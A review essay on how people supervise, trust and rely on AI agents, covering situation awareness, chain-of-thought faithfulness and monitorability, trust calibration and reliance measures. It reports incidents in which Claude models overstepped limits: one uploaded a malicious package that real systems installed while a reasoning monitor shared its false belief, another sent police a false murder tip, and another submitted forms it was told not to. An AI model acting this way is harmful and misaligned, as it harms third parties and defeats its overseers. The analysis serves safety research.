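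She never catches up, but checking in still helps. If she discovered 80% of the decisions each time, the gap would settle at 12.5. She needs better displays and more frequent check-ins, as the classic theory would recommend. Updating itself does harm only if a check-in leaves her with a false belief that she then builds on, perhaps because the agent's summary was wrong. That would be a more serious problem for the theory, and how often it happens depends largely on the quality of agents' reports.

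Neither side has tested whether repeated updating works with agents. The committee judged in 2022 that models and measures from human teams can be applied to human-AI teams. By its own account, machine learning at the time generally did only simple parts of tasks, such as categorising images. The studies it cites for a link between shared awareness and team performance all date from 2019 or earlier, and it lists methods for improving shared awareness with AI as a research gap. Lou and colleagues' commentary poses twenty research questions and reports no new data. Both papers keep the definition of shared awareness, but they differ over whether achieving it is enough.

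Experiments on human-AI teams may not settle this quickly. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 papers into five types of team, and they doubt that findings transfer freely between them. In one paper, the team was a person and a facial recognition system controlling entry to a building. In another, it was two people and an AI photographing targets from the air. Hughes and Habli also quote a definition under which human-AI teaming requires shared situation awareness and shared mental models. Because that definition excludes any group without shared awareness, researchers who adopted it could never find a human-AI team that worked well without it.

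### Written reasoning as a source of awareness

Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, so a developer who has been in meetings can read it to catch up. This helps her only if the written reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects what produced the agent's answer or action.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested faithfulness by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and checking whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint when it changed the answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, but users can't easily look up how much newer ones have improved. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and Anthropic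 and OpenAI evaluate faithfulness in different ways. The paper gives three possible causes of unfaithful reasoning. The model may produce reasons after the fact, or the text may help the computation without showing what it is, or contain a hidden code.

A supervisor may not need a complete account of an agent's reasoning, as long as the text reveals when the agent is about to do something it shouldn't. Researchers call this property monitorability. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that evidence of faithfulness can't stand in for evidence of monitorability, or the reverse. The distinction matters because a model can easily use a hint without mentioning it, as the hint experiment shows, but would probably find it harder to carry out a long plan without writing some of it down.

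An incident at Anthropic shows that an AI agent's reasoning can mislead even when people can read it. In July 2026, the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Its written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. The company therefore reported that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise.

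In September, Anthropic wrote that it had relied too heavily on the model's statements about its own beliefs. Its researchers had since edited the evidence and restarted the model from various points in the transcript. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model's stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore doesn't adequately explain the attack.

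Written reasoning was a better guide in another of the incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its reasoning that the target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, as one would expect if that assumption had been driving its behaviour. Anthropic calls written reasoning a useful but imperfect tool. Researchers had similar trouble after an incident in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, and weren't yet sure when the agent "understood it was taking real world action", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

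Anthropic also checked whether new monitoring programs that read a model's reasoning would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The monitor and the agent would have shared the same false belief about the situation. This supports Lou and colleagues' more serious worry better than anything in their own paper, since it shows that an agent's account can make a supervisor's understanding less accurate. But it is a single run from an unusual exercise, and the supervisor was a program. A person with other sources of information might have done better.

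### Supervising software agents

Programmers are the easiest group in which to study how people supervise agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers set limits for agents in advance, planned with them, watched them work and reviewed the results. The first two steps resemble a human team's briefing before a job, and they can create shared expectations without anyone having to watch the agent.

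Reviewing was difficult, and developers sometimes treated passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This saves time, but the developer then knows only that the code passed the tests. If no test checks what happens to duplicate customers, every test can pass without her knowing that the agent merged them.

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 developers working on their own projects and had them draw diagrams of how they supervised their agents. The researchers started from Thomas Sheridan's account of supervisory control, which he developed for machines such as autopilots and industrial robots. Its stages are planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Their own framework has seven stages, one of which is waiting. A developer who spends that time on something else has to rebuild her awareness when she reviews the work. Applying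 the framework to Reddit discussions, they found that developers had to work to maintain their understanding across several stages, and that some handed part of the supervision to other agents.

In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said they watched an agent's output and intervened when needed. They intervened mostly because the agent had departed from the task's intent, scope or direction, and they wanted agents to pause at similar points. The 21 experienced users in the survey for *Hedwig* (2026) worried most about subtle bugs that pass review (13) and about losing their understanding of the code (12). Yet 11 preferred check-ins only at key milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened.

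These preferences are reasonable, since constant approvals are tiresome. Surveys and interviews show what developers do and want, but they can't establish how much developers know about what an agent is doing. To find that out, researchers would have to stop real agent sessions and ask developers factual questions about the agent's work. Park and colleagues watched people work for about 40 minutes, but the runs in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so the sessions would also need to be long.

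### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites. In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them. On July 18, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It wrote as though it were someone who remembered seeing a person "matching the description", but the page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

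The AI model's false tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms.

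Under the older definitions, this was a failure of team awareness at level 1. The people responsible for the evaluation didn't know that the event had happened, even though they had a transcript of it. Noticing the submitted form didn't require understanding a neural network. Trajectory uncertainty helps explain why the list of prohibitions had a gap, since nobody could foresee everything a model might do on randomly selected pages. But the case provides little evidence about whether repeated updating widens the gap between person and agent, because there was no updating for 72 days. It also shows a limit of team awareness as a concept, because the police had a strong need to know that the tip was false but weren't on the team.

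A different case in the report fits the idea of projection congruence better. Search Engine Journal describes an evaluation in which Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted the form several times, expecting another confirmation page. The model's apparent aim matched the instruction, but it wrongly predicted what the next click would do. Check-ins at milestones don't prevent this kind of error if the agent has to recognise the milestone for itself.

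People also cannot read everything their agents do. For its September assessment, Anthropic automatically scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. At this scale, what people know about their agents depends on what another model detects, and the Mythos 5 incident shows that such a model can accept a false account.

The committee anticipated part of this problem when it discussed "on-the-loop" supervision, in which an AI works too fast or handles too much data for people to catch errors beforehand, but they can still switch it off or change how it behaves. Lou and colleagues recommend requiring fresh permission before an agent goes beyond its original task or commits resources irreversibly. A rule requiring the software to ask a person before submitting any form to a live website would have stopped the police tip, even if nobody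 had foreseen it. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour. In tests, its new blocking measures stopped every case in the report, but the company already knew about those cases.

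## Trust and trust calibration: the attitude and its standard

A developer who leaves an agent to move her company's customer records can't check every step, so she has to take some of its work on trust. John Lee and Katrina See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), think the main use of trust is to guide people's decisions about a machine that is too complicated for them to understand completely. They also gave the usual definition of trust, as the attitude that "an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. By "agent" they mean a person or any automation that acts on someone's behalf.

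People can trust automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Researchers call this kind of overreliance misuse, and they use the term disuse when people reject automation that would have helped them, as operators in some paper mills did with automatic controllers.

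### Between belief and behaviour

Lee and See started from a 1995 theory of trust between people by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman. The theory defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, in the expectation that they will do something important, whether or not one can monitor them. That willingness is close to an intention. Lee and See instead treated trust as an attitude, which comes one step earlier in a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a driver believes that lane-keeping copes with rain, feels comfortable with it, and intends to switch it on when she reaches the motorway. Whether she does may depend on how busy she is.

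How often people follow a system's advice doesn't measure how much they trust it. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) criticises research that treats the share of suggestions developers accept as a measure of trust. Many developers distrust the accuracy of AI assistants but use them anyway.

The concept of trust between people seems to carry over to machines, but the part of the theory that concerns reputation and mutual regard may not. Lee and See describe an experiment in which participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump, in one condition to an automatic controller and in another to what they thought was a second operator. The same controller ran the pump both times. Participants' willingness to delegate to the supposed operator depended on how they thought other people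 saw them. This made no difference with the automatic controller, and their trust was a better predictor of what they did than it had been with the supposed operator.

### What trust rests on

Mayer and his colleagues thought that people judge each other's ability, integrity and benevolence. Lee and See matched these with three kinds of information about a machine.

| Basis | What the user considers | Counterpart between people | A driver's grounds for trusting lane-keeping |
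|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the system does, and how reliably | Ability | It has held the lane for a year |
| Process | How it works, and whether this suits the situation | Integrity | It follows painted lines, which motorways have |
| Purpose | Why its designers built it, and whether this is a use they had in mind | Benevolence | Its makers designed it to keep drivers safe on motorways |

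Trust is fragile when it has only one basis. If the driver trusts the car only because it has never failed, she has no reason to trust it after its first failure. But if she also knows that it failed because the camera couldn't detect the lane lines under snow, she can reasonably keep trusting it on a dry road.

In close relationships, people tend to find each other predictable first and develop faith in each other later. Trust in automation can develop in the opposite order. According to Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, people often assume a new machine is well-intentioned and nearly perfect, then lose trust quickly when they see it make mistakes.

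Lee and See also distinguish three routes by which information affects trust. On the analytic route, people reason about the evidence, for example by estimating how often the system has been right. On the analogical route, they judge the system by its category or reputation. People respond more slowly to a warning that often gives false alarms, but in one study gossip that overstated the alarms' reliability counteracted this. On the affective route, trust comes from feelings. An operator whose plant had moved its controls to a computer said he felt uncomfortable without the sounds and smells of the boiler. Lee and See think that feelings influence reasoning about trust more than the reverse.

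An explanation can affect trust by any of these routes. The National Academies report points out that it may give the user reasons to think through, use a pilot's vocabulary and so gain some of the trust people give pilots, or reassure the user. Only the analytic route, which takes the most time, depends on whether the reasons are good. The report cites studies in which explanations encouraged trust even though they gave people no meaningful new information.

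### Calibration, resolution and specificity

A person's trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, but it can match on average and still be wrong in every case.

Suppose a classifier labels photographs from a wildlife camera, half taken by day and half at night. It is right on 90% of the day images and 60% of the night images, so it is right 75% of the time overall. A user who expects it to be right 75% of the time on every image is calibrated on average. But in 100 images the classifier makes 5 mistakes by day and 20 at night, and she doesn't know that the night images need more attention. If she has time to check 50 images and picks them at random, she will find about half of the 25 mistakes, whereas she would find 20 by checking the night images.

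She lacks what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Her colleague expects 80% by day and 50% at night. He is worse calibrated than she is, because he underestimates the classifier by ten points both day and night, but he would check the right images. Calibration still matters for deciding whether to check at all. If checking an image is only worthwhile when the classifier is less than 85% likely to be right, he will waste time on the daytime images.

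Specificity describes which functions and conditions a person's trust applies to. With high functional specificity, the user trusts the classifier to count animals but not to tell a fox from a jackal. With high temporal specificity, her trust changes as conditions do, for instance when it gets dark. To adjust her trust this way, she needs an accurate mental model of where the classifier fails and enough situation awareness to notice when conditions change.

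People who are more inclined to trust automation are not always worse at supervising it. In one study that Lee and See report, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine. The result is at least a reason not to treat low trust as a sign of good judgement.

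### Warranted trust and persuasive explanations

Someone's trust can be well calibrated by luck. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) therefore call trust warranted if it results from the system's trustworthiness. They define trustworthiness as the system's ability to keep to a "contract", which is whatever the user is counting on it to do. A user might trust the wildlife classifier to recognise foxes but not to keep the camera's location private.

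Their main example is a program with a polished interface. Developers with a large budget tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so a user who trusts the program because it looks professional will often be right. But she would trust it just as much if the developers put a worse model behind the same interface, so her trust is unwarranted. This matters most after an update, when the interface may look the same. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

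Distrust, like trust, can be warranted or unwarranted. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) describes all four combinations and concludes that designers should try to prevent both unwarranted trust and unwarranted distrust.

The definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, make the system better or worse, and measure trust again. Jacovi and colleagues take the size of the change in trust to indicate how much of the trust is warranted. But this isn't enough to show that the trust is at the right level. If the classifier's accuracy fell from 90% to 50% and a user lowered her expectations from 90% to 85%, her trust would have responded to its trustworthiness, but she would now expect far too much.

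Baltes and colleagues describe a related distinction that philosophers make between well-grounded trust, which matches what the trusted party can do, and justified trust, which is based on good evidence. A manager who trusts a system because of convincing but forged test reports has justified trust that isn't well-grounded. Her trust is unwarranted by Jacovi and colleagues' definition, because the forger would have written the same reports about a worse system.

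By the same reasoning, an explanation can produce warranted trust only if it would have been less persuasive had the system been worse. Jacovi and colleagues set two conditions for trust based on a system's reasoning: the user must understand how the system actually reached its output, and that reasoning must match her existing idea of good reasoning for the task. When MYCIN printed its rules, a specialist in infections could have spotted a bad one, but a patient could have found good and bad rules equally impressive. With a language model, even the specialist may not meet the first condition, because the model's written reasoning may not reflect how it actually reached its output.

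Users who can't judge a system's reasoning can still rely on its track record or on an expert's assessment. Trust based on either is also warranted, as long as the system was tested on cases like those the user will face. For example, a year of good results on daytime photographs doesn't warrant trust in the system's results on photographs taken at night.

Explanations can help even when they don't make a system look better. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right only half the time, no better than a coin toss, and an explanation that reveals which kinds of cases the model gets right. The explanation doesn't change the model's accuracy, but it gives the user good reason to trust the model on some cases and distrust it on others.

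The evidence on whether explanations raise trust is mixed. Baltes and colleagues report that explanations don't consistently raise trust and in many cases lower it. Lucas and colleagues conclude from their reading of the research that explanations make users more likely to trust or rely on a system whether or not it is correct. Neither pattern shows on its own whether explanations work, because a fall in trust is a success if the explanation exposed a real flaw.

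### Purpose and benevolence in systems that converse

Purpose is the hardest basis of trust to carry over from people to machines. Lee and See acknowledged that trust between people depends heavily on loyalty and goodwill, whereas automation has no intentions. They turned to the designers' intentions instead, arguing that a machine embodies the purpose people built it for. They also warned that people might attribute motives to machines that speak.

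Some philosophers think that nobody can trust an AI system, because a system that isn't conscious can't betray anyone. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense, as Baltes and colleagues recount. This is a good objection to theories in which trust involves the possibility of betrayal. But Lee and See's definition requires only that a person expects help and could be harmed if it doesn't come, so it applies to both chatbots and autopilots.

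Lucas and colleagues extend Lee and See's model to what they call intelligent automated systems, which can converse and build rapport with the people they work with. Lee and See discussed calibration mainly for performance, while Lucas and colleagues apply it to all three bases of trust. Their example is a warehouse robot that might collide with people.

- A worker's trust in its performance is calibrated if she is right about how well it avoids collisions.
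- Her trust in its process is calibrated if she is right about whether its programming will avoid them consistently.
- Her trust in its purpose is calibrated if she is right about whether the developers, and the employer who installed it, meant to protect her.

She could be right about the developers' intentions and wrong about the programming, which a single overall score for calibration would hide.

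Lucas and colleagues expect workers to trust a robot's benevolence more if it tells them that it cares about their safety. A developer can add that sentence to any robot, however dangerous, so it does not warrant their trust. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), a model from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, separates the cues a system gives from what the user perceives. The robot's statement is a cue and the worker's belief that the robot is benevolent is a perception, but neither shows what the developers intended. ChatGPT's praise for its users after the sycophantic GPT-4o update was the same kind of cue, and some of them probably took it for support.

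Looking to the developers also works less well for systems that learn. Engineers wrote the rules of older autopilots, so they knew what they had built the machine to do. Training can produce behaviour that the developers never intended, as when Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip. Lucas and colleagues would probably count this as a failure of process, since the developers' good intentions didn't reach the algorithm. But that classification would treat two very different robots alike. One bumps into people because its camera is poor, and a better camera would fix it. The other detects people but has learned to keep the boxes moving even when someone is in the way, so a better camera wouldn't help.

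For learned systems, purpose should include the goals that a system's behaviour favours as well as those its developers intended. Researchers can test this by putting goals in conflict and observing what the system does, without assuming that it has good or bad intentions. This changes the content of one basis of trust but not Lee and See's definition of trust.

### When there is no right answer to calibrate to

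Calibration also needs a standard, and Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that many real decisions lack one. They describe a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in thick fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it. The hiker takes that path, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Knowing that she trusted a correct recommendation does little to show whether she made a good decision, because perhaps she should have turned back or waited for the fog to clear.

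Benk and Sokol think that calibration makes three assumptions, all of which can fail:

- There is a known right answer. Anyone with a map can find out which path is shorter, but nobody can know beforehand which one will avoid an injury.
- The standard for judging the advice is stable. People often work out what they want while they are deciding, and the AI's advice may itself change what they want.
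- The decision is fixed. Calibration takes the goals and options as given and asks only whether to follow the recommendation.

Decision theorists call a problem a "small world" if someone could list all its options and outcomes, and a "large world" if not. Benk and Sokol accept calibration for small worlds, such as the industrial settings it came from, but think researchers now apply it to medical, legal and personal advice without checking that it fits. In large worlds, they would rather have AI help people work out their goals and choose a way of deciding. Delegating to the AI is only one such way, alongside following a rule or taking small, reversible steps.

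The hiker is not their strongest example. If trust always means trust to do a particular thing, as Jacovi and colleagues hold, the tool was trustworthy only about distance. A hiker who trusted it to get her down safely was simply overtrusting it, because it couldn't do that. The example does count against the usual experiment, in which researchers would count it as a success that she followed a correct recommendation. The second and third assumptions are harder to defend. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her job may not know what she wants until the conversation is over, so she can't say at the start what she is trusting it to do.

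Benk and Sokol consider the reply that calibration only needs a better mathematical foundation. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) offer part of such a foundation in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. They argue that researchers can call a person's decision bad only if they gave that person enough information to identify the best choice, including how the choice would be scored. Hullman and her colleagues then judge the choice by what the person could have known. Taking an umbrella when rain is likely is a good decision even if the day stays dry, and by the same reasoning an injury doesn't prove that the hiker chose badly. Of the 39 studies they examined that found fault with people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 had given participants enough information in at least one condition.

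Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, supply the other part. They compare a person's results with the best that a rational decision-maker could achieve by choosing between the person's own judgement and the AI's. Suppose the wildlife camera's user only has to say whether each image contains an animal. On her own she is right 75% of the time, day and night, and her mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. Her best policy is to follow the classifier by day and herself at night, which gives

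(90 + 75) / 2 = 82.5% correct.

Under this policy she sides with the classifier in 40% of their disagreements. If she chose that 40% at random, she would still follow the classifier as often as she should, but she would be right only 75% of the time. Guo and colleagues would attribute the whole 7.5-point loss in accuracy to her failure to tell the cases apart, which Lee and See call poor resolution.

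Benk and Sokol answer that this framework works only when the decision problem is already defined. The calculation above needed a list of options, a score for each outcome and a correct label for every image. They take the finding about the 39 studies as support, since it shows how often researchers leave the decision underspecified. Hullman and colleagues conclude from it that research without a well-defined problem should describe people's decisions and not judge them. Benk and Sokol reject this conclusion because they think it excludes the decisions that matter most.

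Hullman and colleagues allow for other standards if their proponents defend them with equal rigour. Benk and Sokol haven't yet done so. They suggest judging whether the person's framing of the decision reflected her goals and whether she chose a suitable strategy, but they give no method for scoring either. They also concede that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's decision successful after a head injury.

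The objection does show that calibration has a limit. There is no calibration score for advice about whether to leave a job, although there can be one for parts of the advice, such as what the chatbot says about notice periods. A friend's advice has the same limit, so machine learning isn't the cause. But autopilots never gave such advice, so researchers on automation could safely assume there was a standard for how much to trust a system, and researchers on language models can't. Calibration depends on that assumption, but the definition of trust doesn't, because a person can expect a system to help her even if nobody could say how much help she should expect.

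### Trust as exploration

Robert Hoffman criticised the concept of calibration, arguing that people don't settle at one level of trust. Hoffman and colleagues propose that users of explainable AI are always exploring. A user might start out sceptical, read a good explanation and come to trust the system with good reason. Then it misclassifies an image in a way that no person would, and she stops believing any of its classifications. Further explanations and experience may lead her to trust it again where she should.

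On this view, the aim is for users to keep finding out when the system's advice deserves trust. This includes learning to recognise when they shouldn't follow it, even though it seems trustworthy or the system is working as designed. The idea suits systems that change, because an update only gives the user something new to explore. It also suits people whose goals change during a decision.

Exploration doesn't remove the need for a standard, though. Hoffman and colleagues describe a user who rejects every classification after one strange mistake as being in a state of unjustified mistrust, and they can call it unjustified only if they know that most of the classifications are right. Lee and See's concepts of resolution and specificity already allow trust to differ between tasks and change over time. Exploration adds an account of how people get from one state to another, and a reason to measure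 trust more than once. Hoffman and colleagues recommend asking about trust after individual trials, partway through a study and at the end. None of the questionnaires they reviewed treats trust as a process.

### What trust questionnaires measure

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that about 89% of publications that measure trust in AI use questionnaires. Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury developed the most common one in 2000 to measure trust in automation. It has 12 statements, seven expressing trust and five expressing distrust. Jian and colleagues found that people who agreed with the trust statements tended to disagree with the distrust statements, and concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale. Many researchers therefore reverse the scores for the five distrust statements and average all 12.

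Scharowski and colleagues tested this with 1,485 people, who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and filled in the questionnaire. A single scale fitted the answers poorly. The fit became acceptable only when they treated trust and distrust as separate. The difference can matter a good deal. Suppose that users answer from 1 to 7. Someone who gives 4 to every statement gets an average of 4. Someone who gives 6 to every statement, and so expresses strong trust and strong distrust together, gets

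(7 × 6 + 5 × 2) / 12 = 4.3.

The usual score makes an indifferent person and a deeply ambivalent one look almost the same.

It is less clear that trust and distrust are two attitudes. Questionnaire responses often split this way simply because people respond differently to negative wording. An ambivalent user may also simply be thinking of a classifier that works by day and fails at night, which she cannot express by rating statements about "the system". Scharowski and colleagues advise reporting the two scores separately, which is sensible under any of these interpretations.

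Researchers also reword the questionnaires, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". By another estimate that Scharowski and colleagues cite, they do this in more than half of publications, and they rarely check whether the new version still measures the same thing. Other questionnaires measure the grounds for trust instead of trust itself, although someone could agree that a system is capable and well-intentioned and still be unwilling to depend on it. For example, *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) describes an initial pool of 21 items, with seven each for performance, process and purpose, including items on faith and benevolence.

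Many studies also leave out vulnerability. Jacovi and colleagues argue that if people have nothing to lose, asking whether they trust a system doesn't measure trust. This criticism seems to apply even to the test by Scharowski and colleagues, whose participants watched the interactions and didn't depend on the result.

The most serious problem for calibration research is that trust scores and the system's capabilities are measured in different units. Nobody can say whether an average of 5.2 out of 7 is too much trust in a classifier that is right 75% of the time. Researchers can therefore show that trust rose or fell, but not that it reached the right level. They could instead ask the wildlife camera's user how many of the next 100 night images the classifier will get right, and compare her answer with the correct figure, 60. This measures the belief behind her trust but may miss how she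 feels about the system, so researchers would still need a questionnaire.

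## Reliance: how explanations change what users do

Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's output or leaving a task to it. Researchers can observe it directly, whereas they have to infer trust. The user of the wildlife camera may expect its classifier to label only 60 of the next 100 night images correctly and still accept all 100 labels because her report is due in an hour. Neither a trust questionnaire nor her estimate of the classifier's accuracy would reveal that she accepted them all.

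Trust generally makes people more likely to rely on a system, but people also rely on systems for other reasons. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions saving time, reducing workload and exploring what a system can do. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes someone who doesn't trust a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option. Conversely, a doctor can think highly of a diagnostic system and still check every result, perhaps because the hospital requires it or because a mistake would be serious.

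Confusing trust with reliance can make experiments seem to contradict each other. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) compares two studies that set out to measure trust. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the researchers defined trust as the share of cases in which people relied on the machine's prediction. Explanations increased that share. In the other, people studied an algorithm for university admissions and rated their trust on a questionnaire, and showing them how the algorithm worked made no difference to their ratings. Both results may be right, because the first study measured reliance and the second measured trust. The paper also cites an experiment in which people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

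### Misuse and disuse

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described misuse and disuse as opposite failures in 1997. Research on AI advice usually applies the distinction to single decisions. People over-rely when they accept wrong advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. Disuse often follows a visible mistake by the system, a pattern psychologists call algorithm aversion.

Someone who accepts a wrong answer hasn't necessarily misused the system. Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time, its user alone is right 70% of the time, and the system's errors follow no pattern she could detect. She does best by accepting every answer, including the ten wrong ones in every hundred. If she overrode it in ten cases picked at random, she would lose about two correct answers. Schemmer and colleagues accept this point and think people should judge advice case by case only when some of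 the system's errors are systematic, as when a classifier fails at night.

### Counting the cases that advice could change

A simple way to measure appropriate reliance is to count how often people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice, but people often agree with a system without relying on it. If a radiologist has already spotted a collapsed lung when the system flags it, she would have given the same answer without the system.

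Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people for an answer, show them the advice, and ask again. They leave out every case in which the first answer matches the advice, and calculate two measures from the rest. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas, which in words are:

Relative AI reliance = (cases where a person who was wrong switches to correct advice) / (cases where a person who was wrong gets correct advice)

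Relative self-reliance = (cases where a person who was right resists wrong advice) / (cases where a person who was right gets wrong advice)

Both run from 0 to 1, and an ideal user scores 1 on both. Here is an invented example with 30 such cases.

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, correct advice (20 cases) | 15 switch | 18 switch |
| Right at first, wrong advice (10 cases) | 4 resist | 2 resist |
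| Correct final answers | 19 | 20 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.40 | 0.20 |

An experiment that measured only accuracy would show a small gain from the explanation, even though people resisted errors half as often. Someone who switched every time without reading anything would also have got 20 right. The gain also depends on the mix of cases. With 15 cases of each kind and the same rates of switching and resisting, the explanation would lower the average number of correct answers from 17.25 to 16.5.

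*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a real experiment. People shown explanations with examples switched to correct advice more often than people shown only which features mattered, but resisted wrong advice less often than people shown no explanation. The sizes of these effects are very uncertain. The first difference could be anywhere from 0.3% to 32.9%, and the second from 1.0% to 24.6%.

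Researchers haven't agreed on these measures. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach and another ten used the simpler counts. If a person and an AI system both give the same wrong answer and the person sticks to it, the simpler counts include this as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues exclude it. Over-reliance rates from different studies therefore often can't be compared.

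Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the advice may also reduce over-reliance, according to evidence cited in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026). Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review collected answers in stages, usually with the person's own answer first, so they may underestimate over-reliance in ordinary use, where people often see the AI's answer first. Like calibration, both measures also need a right answer to score against.

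### More agreement without better judgement

By 2020, several experiments seemed to show that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in these experiments was usually more accurate than the people. In one experiment, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone reached 87%. Anything that makes people follow such a system more often will improve their accuracy, whether or not they understand it better.

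They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Online workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 completed the task in each condition. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a short written argument for the logic questions.

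On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. With the AI's answer and confidence they reached 89%, which was better than either the people or the AI alone. Adding highlighted words gave 88%, which was not significantly different. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either. But on the beer reviews and the logic questions, people with explanations did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

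The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about these, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on this task and so learned to discount its advice. In one condition for both kinds of review, a person chose which phrases to highlight. This didn't significantly improve accuracy, so poor automatic explanations are unlikely to be the whole problem.

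Later evidence is mostly consistent with this. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in performance between people who received an AI's advice with explanations and those who received the advice alone. Gains and losses can cancel out in such an average, as they did with the beer reviews. Raees and Papangelis list example-based and feature-importance explanations among the methods with no effect on appropriate reliance, although individual studies of each have found effects.

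In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on people's willingness to follow advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which was not a significant difference. If an AI is right more often than it is wrong, persuading people to agree with it more will raise a score that combines both kinds of advice, even if people judge the advice no better than before.

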